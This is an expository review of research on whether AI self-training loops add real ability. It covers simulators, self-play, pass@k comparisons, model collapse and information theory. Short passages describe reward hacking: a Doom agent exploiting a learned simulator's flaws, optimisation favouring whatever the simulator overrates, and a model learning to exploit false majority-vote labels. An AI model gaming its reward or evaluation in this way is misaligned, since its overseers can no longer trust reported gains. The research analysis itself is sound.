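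*Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4's training with that of language models. Both learn from a large body of data, then practise on sequences they generate themselves. In a language model, however, the agent and the world model are the same network. If that network also predicts the results of its actions and evaluates them, it gets no outside feedback.

### Why a simulator is a limited judge

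Small errors add up over a long simulation. If a simulator is right 98% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that 50 steps in a row are all right is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

Over 20,000 steps, even 99.99% accuracy per step would leave a 14% chance of a perfect sequence. This calculation overstates the problem when errors are harmless, such as a leaf of the wrong shade. It can also understate the problem, because one error may lead to a situation the simulator has never seen, where further errors are more likely.

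Hafner and colleagues took several precautions against this build-up. They started each imagined sequence from a recording, and they slightly corrupted the simulator's earlier frames when it predicted the next one, so that it would be less sensitive to imperfections in its own output. They also penalized Dreamer 4 for moving too far from a frozen copy of the agent that imitated human players, which kept it closer to situations that the recordings cover.

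Optimisation creates a separate problem. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are each worth 10 points, using a simulator whose estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 15 points on average, even though it is worth 10, because the agent has selected the plan with the largest overestimate. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, so it tends to move the agent towards whatever the simulator overrates.

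*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that learned to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom. In one version, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, and it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly less than an agent acting at random. Making the simulator more unpredictable lowered average survival in the simulator to 918 steps but raised it in the real game to 1,092, so choosing an agent by simulated results alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

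The third premise therefore needs a qualification. It treats an accurate world model as an alternative to an outside check, which is reasonable for AlphaZero because its model of chess is the actual rules of the game. A simulator learned from data can help an agent learn more from past observations, but it can't show that those observations were sufficient. As the agent improves, it reaches situations the data doesn't cover, and only new observations can show whether the simulator predicts them correctly.

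### Questions from documents

Documents can supply some correction without a simulator. In SPICE (Self-Play In Corpus Environments), which Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduce in *SPICE*, one language model plays both proposer and solver, but only the proposer sees the source material:

1. The proposer, called the Challenger, reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. It writes a question and takes the reference answer from the passage.
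2. The solver, called the Reasoner, attempts the question eight times without seeing the passage.
3. A program compares its answers with the reference.
4. Both roles earn rewards, and the shared weights change.

The Challenger's reward for a valid question is

r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), with v = s(1 − s),

where s is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is highest, at 1, when half the attempts succeed, and falls to 0.37 when only one in eight does. AZR's reward, by contrast, is highest at one success in eight.

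The Challenger sees a passage that is hidden from the Reasoner, so it can draw on knowledge the Reasoner may lack. In R-Zero, where both roles rely on the same knowledge, the share of majority-vote labels that were correct fell from 79% to 63% during training. Liu, Jin and colleagues compared SPICE with R-Zero, AZR and a version in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions, averaging scores over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

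| Starting model | Before training | Questions from the 32B model | R-Zero | AZR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 35.8% | 43.0% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 43.0% | 45.6% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker, 3B | 14.7% | 21.0% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker, 8B | 20.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

SPICE did best with every starting model, but the documents account for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison on the 4B model, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them, so the version without documents made about 60% of the improvement. The reward mattered about as much as the documents. With documents but AZR's reward for the Challenger, the model scored 40.7%, compared with 44.9% for the full system.

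Some of the detailed results also need independent confirmation. For the 8B OctoThinker model, SPICE's score exactly equals the best competing score on seven of the eleven tests, which would be surprising for separately trained models.

A document also guarantees less about an answer when the question needs more reasoning, because the model itself picks out the reference answer and nothing else confirms that it follows from the passage. Early in training, the Challenger asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later it invented an alien moon and asked how far away its star must be to produce a perfect eclipse. The figure in the passage was the right answer only because the Challenger had also got the geometry right.

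People wrote the documents that SPICE uses, but not as exercises, and nobody added questions or labels. The researchers chose collections rich in mathematics and reasoning, and this choice affected what the model learned. Training on mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics scores, while the general collection gave the best general reasoning scores. SPICE therefore avoids human-curated tasks but still depends on human knowledge.

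It also extends self-play to subjects that have no program to check the answers, which weakens the fourth premise, but it covers only what someone has already written down correctly. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that any fixed collection will eventually run out of useful material, so a self-improving system should look for new sources that suit its current abilities.

### Where the correction should come from

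Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that predicting text is the wrong foundation. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes machines that learn a world model mainly by observation and plan by predicting the results of possible actions. The world model predicts an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that pursues this approach.

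V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, put the idea into practice. After training on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The robot uses the model to simulate sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from a new camera image.

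LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to drift. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. This calculation is the same as for the 50-step simulation and has the same weakness, because a model that backtracks can recover from an error. The calculation also applies to LeCun's own world models when they predict far ahead. The robot using V-JEPA 2 avoids much of the problem by checking the real scene after every action.

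*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and Aljaddouh, 2026) makes a related case. It introduces FLUX, an environment whose rules are given entirely in ordinary language, and compares language models with reinforcement-learning agents. The language models attempted invalid actions and lost track of the state. But the reinforcement-learning agents worked directly with the state and had trained in the environment, so the comparison doesn't show that language models couldn't learn the task with similar training.

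David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, put more weight on where the reward comes from. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that human data will limit AI systems to what people already know, and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. It says rewards should come from an action's measured consequences, not from a person's opinion of the action beforehand. A fitness assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Any one of these numbers is easy to game, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's feedback adjust how the system combines them.

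Others think language models with tools already have enough contact with the world. A model that runs code, queries a database or operates an instrument receives results it didn't write. Yang and colleagues describe these results as data the model gains through trial and error. The Othello and story-tracking results support this view because they show that models can learn about states from sequences of symbols. The Manhattan results weaken it, because a model with a faulty map may not detect that a turn needs checking.

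None of these researchers defends a strictly closed loop. LeCun and those who rely on tools disagree mainly about whether a model trained mostly on text can make good use of the corrections it receives. V-JEPA 2 is evidence that learning from video works for simple robot movements, but it doesn't show that a language model with the same feedback would fail. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same number of real interactions and compare how well they handle new situations.

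### Slow, costly and ambiguous feedback

Code and games can provide feedback millions of times a day, but most real-world feedback is slower. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on recordings partly because a half-trained robot can be unsafe to run and takes a long time to learn from its own actions. R1-Zero's training used 16 answers to each question and ran for 10,400 steps, so at least 166,400 answers would have needed checking even if each step had used only one question. A laboratory that completed one experiment an hour, day and night, would take 19 years to produce that many results.

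Feedback is even slower in medicine. Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients who have a stroke within five years from 5% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 13,400 patients for five years, split evenly into two groups. An AI system that learned only from such trials would improve very slowly. It could use a quicker measurement such as blood pressure, but a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing strokes.

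Automation speeds up some experiments without making the results easier to interpret. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Its software identified each product from the way the powder scattered X-rays. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis was unreliable and that many of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The X-ray measurements came from outside the system, but the software that interpreted them assumed a more ordered structure, so a model trained on its identifications would have learned to repeat the mistake.

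## Whether self-training adds ability or surfaces what was there

Even when feedback is fast and reliable, as it is for code, a model may score higher after training because it can solve problems it couldn't solve before, which is new ability. It may also score higher because it more reliably solves problems it already solved occasionally, which is amplification. Amplification makes a model more useful, but a training loop that only amplifies will eventually stop producing gains because there will be no occasional successes left to make reliable.

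### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers distinguish the two by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 5% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. The average over both problems depends heavily on the number of attempts:

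| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 8 | 21% | 50% |
| 64 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does ten times as well as the base model, because training has made a rare success on the first problem common. With 28 or more attempts, the base model is ahead, because it sometimes solves the second problem and the trained model no longer does. If training had added ability without losing any, the trained model would still be ahead with many attempts.

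Pass@k can overstate or understate a model's ability. A large k gives a model more chances to guess the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time.

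### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. Their mathematics tests covered three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on six benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results in programming and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

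The narrowing appeared even on problems the model was trained on. In a run on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Guessing is also much less likely to work in programming, where an answer has to pass every unit test.

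Further checks suggested that training amplified abilities the base model already had. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap at large k.

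By contrast, a 7B model trained by distillation, on reasoning written by a stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every k. The added ability came from the stronger model, as we would expect from the third premise of the argument against closed loops.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, calls ProRL the clearest evidence that training can add new ability. This 2025 project trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks, penalising it for drifting from a reference copy and periodically resetting that copy. Strozzi reports that ProRL raised pass@k at every k, and that the trained model solved some problems its base model had failed on every attempt. The trained model also reportedly succeeded at graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours, on graphs of sizes it had not seen in training.

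The two results are compatible if short training on familiar problems narrows the range of problems a model can solve and long training on varied ones widens it. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with RLVR at a larger scale could eventually overtake its base model.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer a more recent reply. They blame the narrow reach on problems that the model fails every time, because RLVR can't learn from them. Their method adds a little outside help:

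1. The model attempts each training problem 256 times, which shows how many attempts it needs for a first success.
2. A teacher supplies worked solutions to 20 problems, half of which the model rarely solves and half of which it hasn't solved in 256 attempts. The model trains on these solutions.
3. RLVR continues on a mix of problems chosen to include enough successes to learn from.

After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, across five models and three mathematics tests. Two of the tests were AIME exams, where lucky guesses can raise the score. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by only 0.5 points on average, so the narrowing may often be slight.

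Each round used only twenty worked solutions, compared with the 800,000 examples in R1's fine-tuning. But the model needed them because it couldn't produce those solutions itself, so the result doesn't show that self-training can teach a model to solve new kinds of problems without a teacher.

### Tests on self-teaching systems

AZR might escape this limit because it keeps generating new coding exercises instead of working through a fixed set. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared AZR's 3B and 7B coding versions with their base models on programming tests and AIME. AZR did better with few attempts per problem (small k), and the base models did better with many (large k). The base models' lead was not statistically significant, so self-play didn't clearly narrow the range of problems the models could solve, but it didn't widen that range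 either.

The proposer set harder questions as training went on, so harder practice alone wasn't enough to expand the range of problems AZR could solve. AZR's outputs also became less varied, as they do in RLVR. Training both the proposer and the solver reduced variety faster than training the solver with the proposer frozen. Chae and colleagues suggest that encouraging more varied tasks might help.

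They also argue that the limit is fundamental. AZR is RLVR on tasks that the model writes, and RLVR can't make a solution more likely if the base model gives it zero probability. But a language model gives almost any string of tokens some probability, however small, so the practical limit is that the loop can't reward a solution until an attempt produces it.

Strozzi tested self-training without a teacher in a small programming language for rearranging text. It's easy to write a random program and run it, but hard to work backwards from the results to the program. A task might show "Ada Lovelace → A. Lovelace" and "Alan Turing → A. Turing". A program that always writes "A." before the surname fits both examples but fails on Grace Hopper, so an interpreter also checks each program on hidden examples.

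The model was a version of Qwen3-4B already trained on programs with up to three parts. It wrote programs for new tasks, and the next version trained only on the programs that passed the hidden examples. Strozzi did this twice and tested the result on two sets of 200 tasks. The harder set included programs with four parts.

| Tasks | Model | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% |
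| Easier | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | Before self-training | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model solves more tasks than the starting model when each gets 8 attempts per task, but fewer when each gets 64. Strozzi ran the whole training process four times, and the starting model was ahead at 64 attempts every time, by 6 to 15 tasks. This consistency makes the result more credible, although all four runs used the same starting model and the same small language.

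More varied training data didn't prevent the narrowing. The number of different correct programs the loop collected per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, but the trained model's attempts covered fewer tasks. Strozzi suggests the exact check may be part of the reason, since it rewards only solutions the model has already found rather than exploration.

### Gains that are measurement noise

Claims of new ability often rest on problems that a model failed before training and solved afterwards. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens by chance. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each of 60 AIME problems 128 times, then repeated the test without training the model. On the second test, it solved 7 of the 25 problems (28%) that it had never solved on the first, which would count as new ability by the usual definition.

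Testing each problem only once has a similar flaw. When the untrained model took the same 200 competition problems twice, it solved six that it had failed the first time and failed nine that it had solved, even though it should have given its single most likely answer each time. Most of these changes occurred because servers process requests in batches, which slightly alters the calculations. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

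Requiring two successes instead of one didn't fully solve the problem, so Xu and colleagues combined eleven tests of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem. They then checked whether a trained model's success rate was higher than chance would explain. This method found no false gains when they held out each of the eleven tests in turn.

They then compared three kinds of fine-tuning on the same stream of problems, with similar numbers of examples. The right-hand column covers the 22 AIME problems that the base model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

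| Source of training solutions | Runs | Change in AIME accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, selected by majority vote | 3 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| The model, selected by answer key | 1 | +1.8 | 2 |
| A stronger model, selected by answer key | 3 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

Self-training barely helped with rarely solved problems, even with an answer key. Training on the stronger model's solutions (distillation) helped much more, and a further test showed that its larger overall gain didn't fully explain this. But on the ten problems the base model had never solved, the difference between distillation and majority voting was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that even distillation enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

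This is also a reason for caution about ProRL, since part of its evidence comes from problems that the base model never solved. Strozzi found something similar on a smaller scale. For some kinds of program, the model solved none of the tasks in groups of three to five, but it solved 5–38% of tasks of the same kinds in a larger sample.

### Decline under an exact check

Training can also destroy ability while the average score rises. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,163 mathematics problems of medium difficulty, where gains and losses would both be easy to see. Self-training with an answer key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems that it had solved more than half the time. Chance would account for about 8 of these losses. More than half of the losses were larger than any change in the untrained model.

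The decline can be much more severe. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7B Qwen-2.5 model on competitive programming and rewarded it only when its code passed an automatic grader. The success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, though the kind of task never changed. The reward came from running the code, whereas in the majority-vote collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, the model had learned to exploit false labels.

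That curve comes from a single run, so Lin also ran chains of shorter training periods. Success rates peaked at 94–100% in each of three successive 50-step periods. Without any restraint on the model, they ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a strong penalty for moving away from a reference model, they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin suggests that the penalty made recovery harder because the reference model for each new period was the damaged version from the end of the last one.

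Changing the training algorithm didn't prevent the declines either. In 20-step periods with several random seeds, the 7B model's success rate ended on average about 17 points below its peak. The drop was almost the same with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm, as with GRPO, the algorithm used for R1-Zero.

The 17-point figure probably exaggerates the decline. The highest of 20 noisy measurements will usually be above the last one, even if the model hasn't changed. Noise with a standard deviation of about 9 points would be enough to produce that gap. The measurements do look noisy. When Lin restarted training from a version labelled "collapsed", the model initially succeeded 41% of the time before falling to zero. Noise is a less convincing explanation for repeated falls from nearly 100% to below 10%.

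Lin proposes that training first strengthens useful habits, then narrows the model to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. As this continues, the model loses some of its general programming ability. The explanation fits the pass@k results, but it remains an interpretation because Lin didn't track the variety of the model's solutions during training. The evidence from multiple runs also comes from one model family, Qwen-2.5. In a single trial on Gemma-3-4B, the score rose from zero to 32.8% and fell back to zero.

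Stopping each training period soon after its peak and carrying the best version forward gave the 7B model an average success rate of 22.2% after ten periods, compared with 11.8% for ordinary REINFORCE. Lin puts the untrained model at 25.0%, so neither method produced a lasting gain on this measure. On another set of Python problems, however, models trained for five periods scored 41.5%, above the 34.2% of an untrained 32B model. An exact check doesn't guarantee steady improvement, but the size of the decline depends on how researchers measure it.

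### Whether amplification can build on itself

Making rare successes reliable is valuable even if it adds no new ability. A person who asks for one answer gains little from a correct solution that appears once in 256 attempts, especially if nothing can pick it out from the others. There is also much room for further gains of this kind. Yue and colleagues found that, with six RLVR algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

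Repeated amplification could also lead to new ability, because each round starts from a better model. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is

0.5^30 ≈ 1 in a billion,

so no practical number of attempts would be likely to find it. If practice on shorter proofs raises the success rate to 90% per step, the chance of a complete proof becomes

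0.9^30 ≈ 4%.

A group of 16 attempts would then include a complete proof about half the time, and the next round could reward it. The base model could already produce each step, but not the whole proof. On long problems, training that makes a model more likely to get each step right can therefore give it the ability to solve the whole problem.

AlphaZero shows that self-training can add ability. Its search found better moves than its network would have chosen alone, so each round of training had better moves to learn from. Strozzi's loop, by contrast, selected from the model's own attempts and had no search to improve them.

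The gains shrank from one round to the next. On the easier tasks, the success rate in eight attempts, averaged over the four runs, rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks, it rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8. If each round made the next more productive, the gains should have grown. But two rounds are too few to settle the question, and programs with at most four parts leave little room for the effect in the 30-step example.

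The loss of rare successes is a more serious obstacle. In the two-problem example, the trained model never solves the second problem, so the next round can't build on it. Training on other problems might restore the model's ability to solve it, since Wilson and colleagues found, using majority voting, that training on one problem can improve answers to others. But Xu and colleagues' self-trained models improved on at most two of the 22 rarely solved problems, which a later round would most need.

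These experiments may also have been too short. Xu and colleagues trained for about 270 steps, compared with thousands in ProRL, and could easily have missed an effect that takes much longer to appear. ProRL therefore remains the best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than amplify abilities a model already has. A stronger test would be to train a model for as long as ProRL did, give an untrained copy the same number of attempts, and check whether the trained model still solved more problems.

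## Whether a closed loop can create new information

A theorem from information theory shows that processing data can't increase the information the data contain about the world. But this doesn't prove that a model learning only from its own outputs can never know more than it did at the start. If that were true, self-improvement would be impossible in principle, and longer training would make no difference.

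### The data-processing inequality

Suppose someone flips a fair coin. A witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result, and a journalist whose only source is the witness writes an article about it. In information theory, the mutual information between the result X and an account Y, written I(X;Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. The flip has one bit of uncertainty, and the witness's report removes 0.53 bits of it on average.

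The data-processing inequality applies when Z depends on X only through Y, as the article depends on the coin only through the witness. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The journalist can't get more than 0.53 bits by thinking harder or writing more drafts. A second, equally reliable witness whose errors are independent would raise the total to 0.74 bits, because the second report doesn't pass through the first witness.

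Suppose a model's original training data left it unsure of the date of a treaty. In a closed loop, further rounds of self-training can make the model more confident in a date, but they can't add information about which date is correct. Looking the date up avoids this limit because the information then comes from outside the loop.

The inequality limits information about X, not skill in using information. For example, a student who factors 8,633 into 89 and 97 learns that it is not prime. In information theory, this is not new information, because the answer already follows from the rules of arithmetic. There is no uncertainty to remove, so both sides of the inequality are zero.

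### What computation can add

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine whether White can force a win from any given position. Under the inequality's definition of information, a beginner who knows the rules already has all the information about the game. The beginner still loses, because working out the consequences of the rules takes far more calculation than anyone can do during a game.

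Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use AlphaZero to show that the standard theory of information fits this case badly. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, and the program saw no human games, yet training produced a large network that plays better than any person. By the usual measures, the program learned almost nothing. But training turned consequences of the rules that could not be worked out in practice into weights that pick a good move quickly.

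*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) gives a simpler example, shown here with eight digits. A file contains seven zeros and a single 1, and the task is to say where the 1 is. The answer is three bits of information, all of which are in the file. A program with time to read only four digits finds the 1 half the time and otherwise narrows it to four positions, so it gets two bits on average. More time brings it closer to three bits without changing the file.

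An experiment in the same paper tests the idea with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of bits. A predictor saw the first 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A program that searched for rules consistent with the 16 bits and averaged their predictions reached 75% once it could search the longest rules. The test favours the search, because the hidden rules came from the same list of 11,250 candidates that it searched. Still, the program's accuracy rose as its search widened, even though it saw the same 16 bits.

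So the inequality allows a loop to get better at chess, mathematics or programming without any new facts about the world, but the loop has to work out the consequences correctly. AlphaZero used the rules of chess to determine which moves were legal and who had won. A language model that plays both sides without a program to check the rules could make an illegal move, count the game as a win and train on it.

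### Learnable information

Mutual information can't measure this kind of progress, since it counts everything that follows from known rules as already known. Entropy is the standard measure of the information in a dataset, but it is highest for random noise, from which a model learns nothing useful.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Imagine compressing a dataset X into two parts, a program P that predicts the data and a list of the details the program fails to predict. A longer program is worth including only if it shortens the list by more than its own length. The best program is

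P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }, over programs P that finish within time T,

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives the data. The two parts of the total are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, or learnable information. H_T is whatever still looks random to a learner with that much time.

| Data | Learnable structure, S_T | Apparent randomness, H_T |
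|---|---|---|
| 0101010101… | low | low |
| Coin flips | low | high |
| Output of a strong pseudorandom generator | low | high |
| Code for a complex algorithm | high | moderate |

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string that looks random. If a 128-bit key produces a million bits, a learner with unlimited time could try every key and reduce the string to a short program. To a learner with a realistic amount of computing time, the string is a million bits of noise. The generator has made the data harder to predict without adding anything worth learning.

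Other calculations do add structure. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. A learner with unlimited time could simulate every step using only those rules. A learner with less time does better to recognise recurring shapes, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and learn how they interact. It then learns more structure than is in the program that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues therefore reject the claim that a model can't learn more from data than went into producing them.

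Epiplexity is a limited guide to self-improvement because it counts structure whether or not anyone can use it. A loop could keep learning about cellular automata without getting any better at medicine. The mathematical guarantee is also modest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of their length, and they acknowledge that this is far less than some natural data seem to contain. The pretraining experiments that began from random weights are better evidence that generated structure can be useful, because those models improved at predicting real data.

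### Model collapse

A loop can also lose information that it had. Suppose an event makes up 1% of the real data, and a model learns from a sample of 100 examples. The chance that the event is missing from the sample is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If a rare event is missing from a model's sample and the model reproduces the frequencies in that sample, it gives the event a probability of zero. Its outputs will never contain the event, so neither will the training data of any successor trained only on those outputs. Language models give nearly every string some probability, so in practice they lose rare content gradually.

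The loss adds up over generations. Zenil measures diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ,

V = 1 − Σ qᵢ²,

where qᵢ is the probability of outcome i. If each generation replaces its training data with N samples from the previous one, expected diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/N each time. With 100 samples, half of it is gone after 69 generations, and eventually a single outcome remains.

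Models can degrade when they train on the outputs of earlier models, a problem researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made the problem widely known by training each new model on data generated by the previous one. According to *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a theoretical master's thesis, rare patterns fade first, while average performance still looks stable. Later generations produce a narrower range of outputs, more factual errors and, in extreme cases, nonsense. Model collapse caused concern because the web, the main source of pretraining data, was filling up with text written by language models.

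However, developers don't have to throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked in 2024 what happens if the synthetic data join the real data instead of replacing them, and found that this avoids the collapse. The sampling example shows why. Start with 100 real examples and let each generation add 100 more, drawn from everything collected so far. When the collection reaches m batches, its expected diversity falls only by a factor of

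1 − 1/(100m²).

These losses shrink so quickly that the collection keeps about 99.4% of its original diversity no matter how many generations follow. Ott proves similar results for two simple statistical models, which collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in use.

There is some disagreement about how little synthetic data is harmful. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share can trigger collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that adding more data stops improving the model, whereas Shumailov and colleagues described a decline from one generation to the next. Keeping the real data could therefore prevent the decline without removing the limit on improvement.

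Most systems that teach themselves to reason also select among their outputs instead of copying all of them. They may still lose variety, as the pass@k results suggest, and selection may contribute to that loss as well as sampling. The mathematics of copying alone can't show whether such a system will improve.

### Imitation and outside data

An early version of Zenil's paper claimed to prove that collapse is inevitable as the share of real data in training approaches zero. The revised version drops this claim and makes a narrower one, that matching its own outputs gives a model no direction in which to improve. If a model with output distribution Q trains a successor R to predict its outputs, the successor's average loss is

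H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R).

The student can't change the entropy H(Q), and the divergence is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible student is an exact copy of the teacher.

Few self-improvement loops use pure imitation, so the result rules out little by itself. A loop that filters its outputs trains on a reweighted distribution, like the one Song and colleagues used to define the generation-verification gap. The best student copies that distribution, so whether it improves depends entirely on the weights. Zenil argues that any improvement comes from whatever sets those weights, whether a proof checker or the model's own evaluation of its outputs, and that researchers should count that source as part of the system.

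Zenil also works out how much outside data a loop needs to stay close to a reference distribution P, such as the distribution of human text. In round t, a share a_t of the training data comes from P and the rest from the current model:

Q_{t+1} = a_t P + (1 − a_t) Q_t.

Each round multiplies the model's distance from P by 1 − a_t, so after t rounds

Q_t − P = (1 − a_0)(1 − a_1)…(1 − a_{t−1}) (Q_0 − P).

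If outside data make up 1/2 of the first round, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, the remaining error is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which approaches zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, and at least half of the error always remains.

| Rounds | Error left with shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4… | Error left with shares 1/4, 1/9, 1/16… |
|---|---|---|
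| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| No limit | 0 | 50% |

The share of outside data approaches zero in both cases, but the error can disappear only in the first. As long as no round uses outside data alone, the error disappears only if the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. They do in the first case, though very slowly, but in the second they add up to only about 0.64.

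Zenil acknowledges that this model is simplified. It assumes that every successor reproduces its training mixture exactly. With finite samples, the number of outside examples in each round also has to keep growing, or sampling noise will outweigh the correction. Some corrections can't be expressed as a share of the data. For example, a proof checker can reject a bad proof even if the model wrote every example. The formula also measures how close the model is to P, so a loop with no remaining error would match human text but not surpass it.

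### Models that make testable predictions

Zenil argues that a system can go beyond its data only if it has explicit models that it can run and test. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a system that only reproduces observed frequencies has no basis for predicting 10. A system that proposes the rule "list the even numbers in order" predicts 10 and then 12. The rule may be wrong, since endless other rules begin with the same four numbers, but the next observation can reveal the error. The system should therefore propose such models, work out what they predict, compare the predictions with independent evidence, and keep the models that pass.

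Zenil tested part of this on the hidden rules. Each run began with eight known bits and added one per round for 14 rounds. In the closed version, the system's current best rule supplied the new bit. In the open versions, the bit came from the true sequence, either at a random position or where the candidate rules disagreed most.

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden rules recovered |
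|---|---|---|
| The current best rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True sequence, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True sequence, most disputed position | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence the system had accepted, so internal agreement did not show which loops were working. The closed loop was almost bound to agree, because its rule supplied its own evidence and there was no second opinion or vote that might have replaced the rule. The result confirms the argument for the simplest closed loop but is only weak evidence about more elaborate ones. Letting the system choose positions did help, as it recovered the rules in about 5 rounds on average, compared with about 7 when positions were random.

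Zenil favours methods that give more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, following a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The evidence for these methods is mixed. In the experiment with 16 fixed bits, weighting all the consistent rules equally gave the best predictions, at 75%, while weighting them by program length gave 65%. Another measure of simplicity recovered the exact rule most often, 37.5% of the time.

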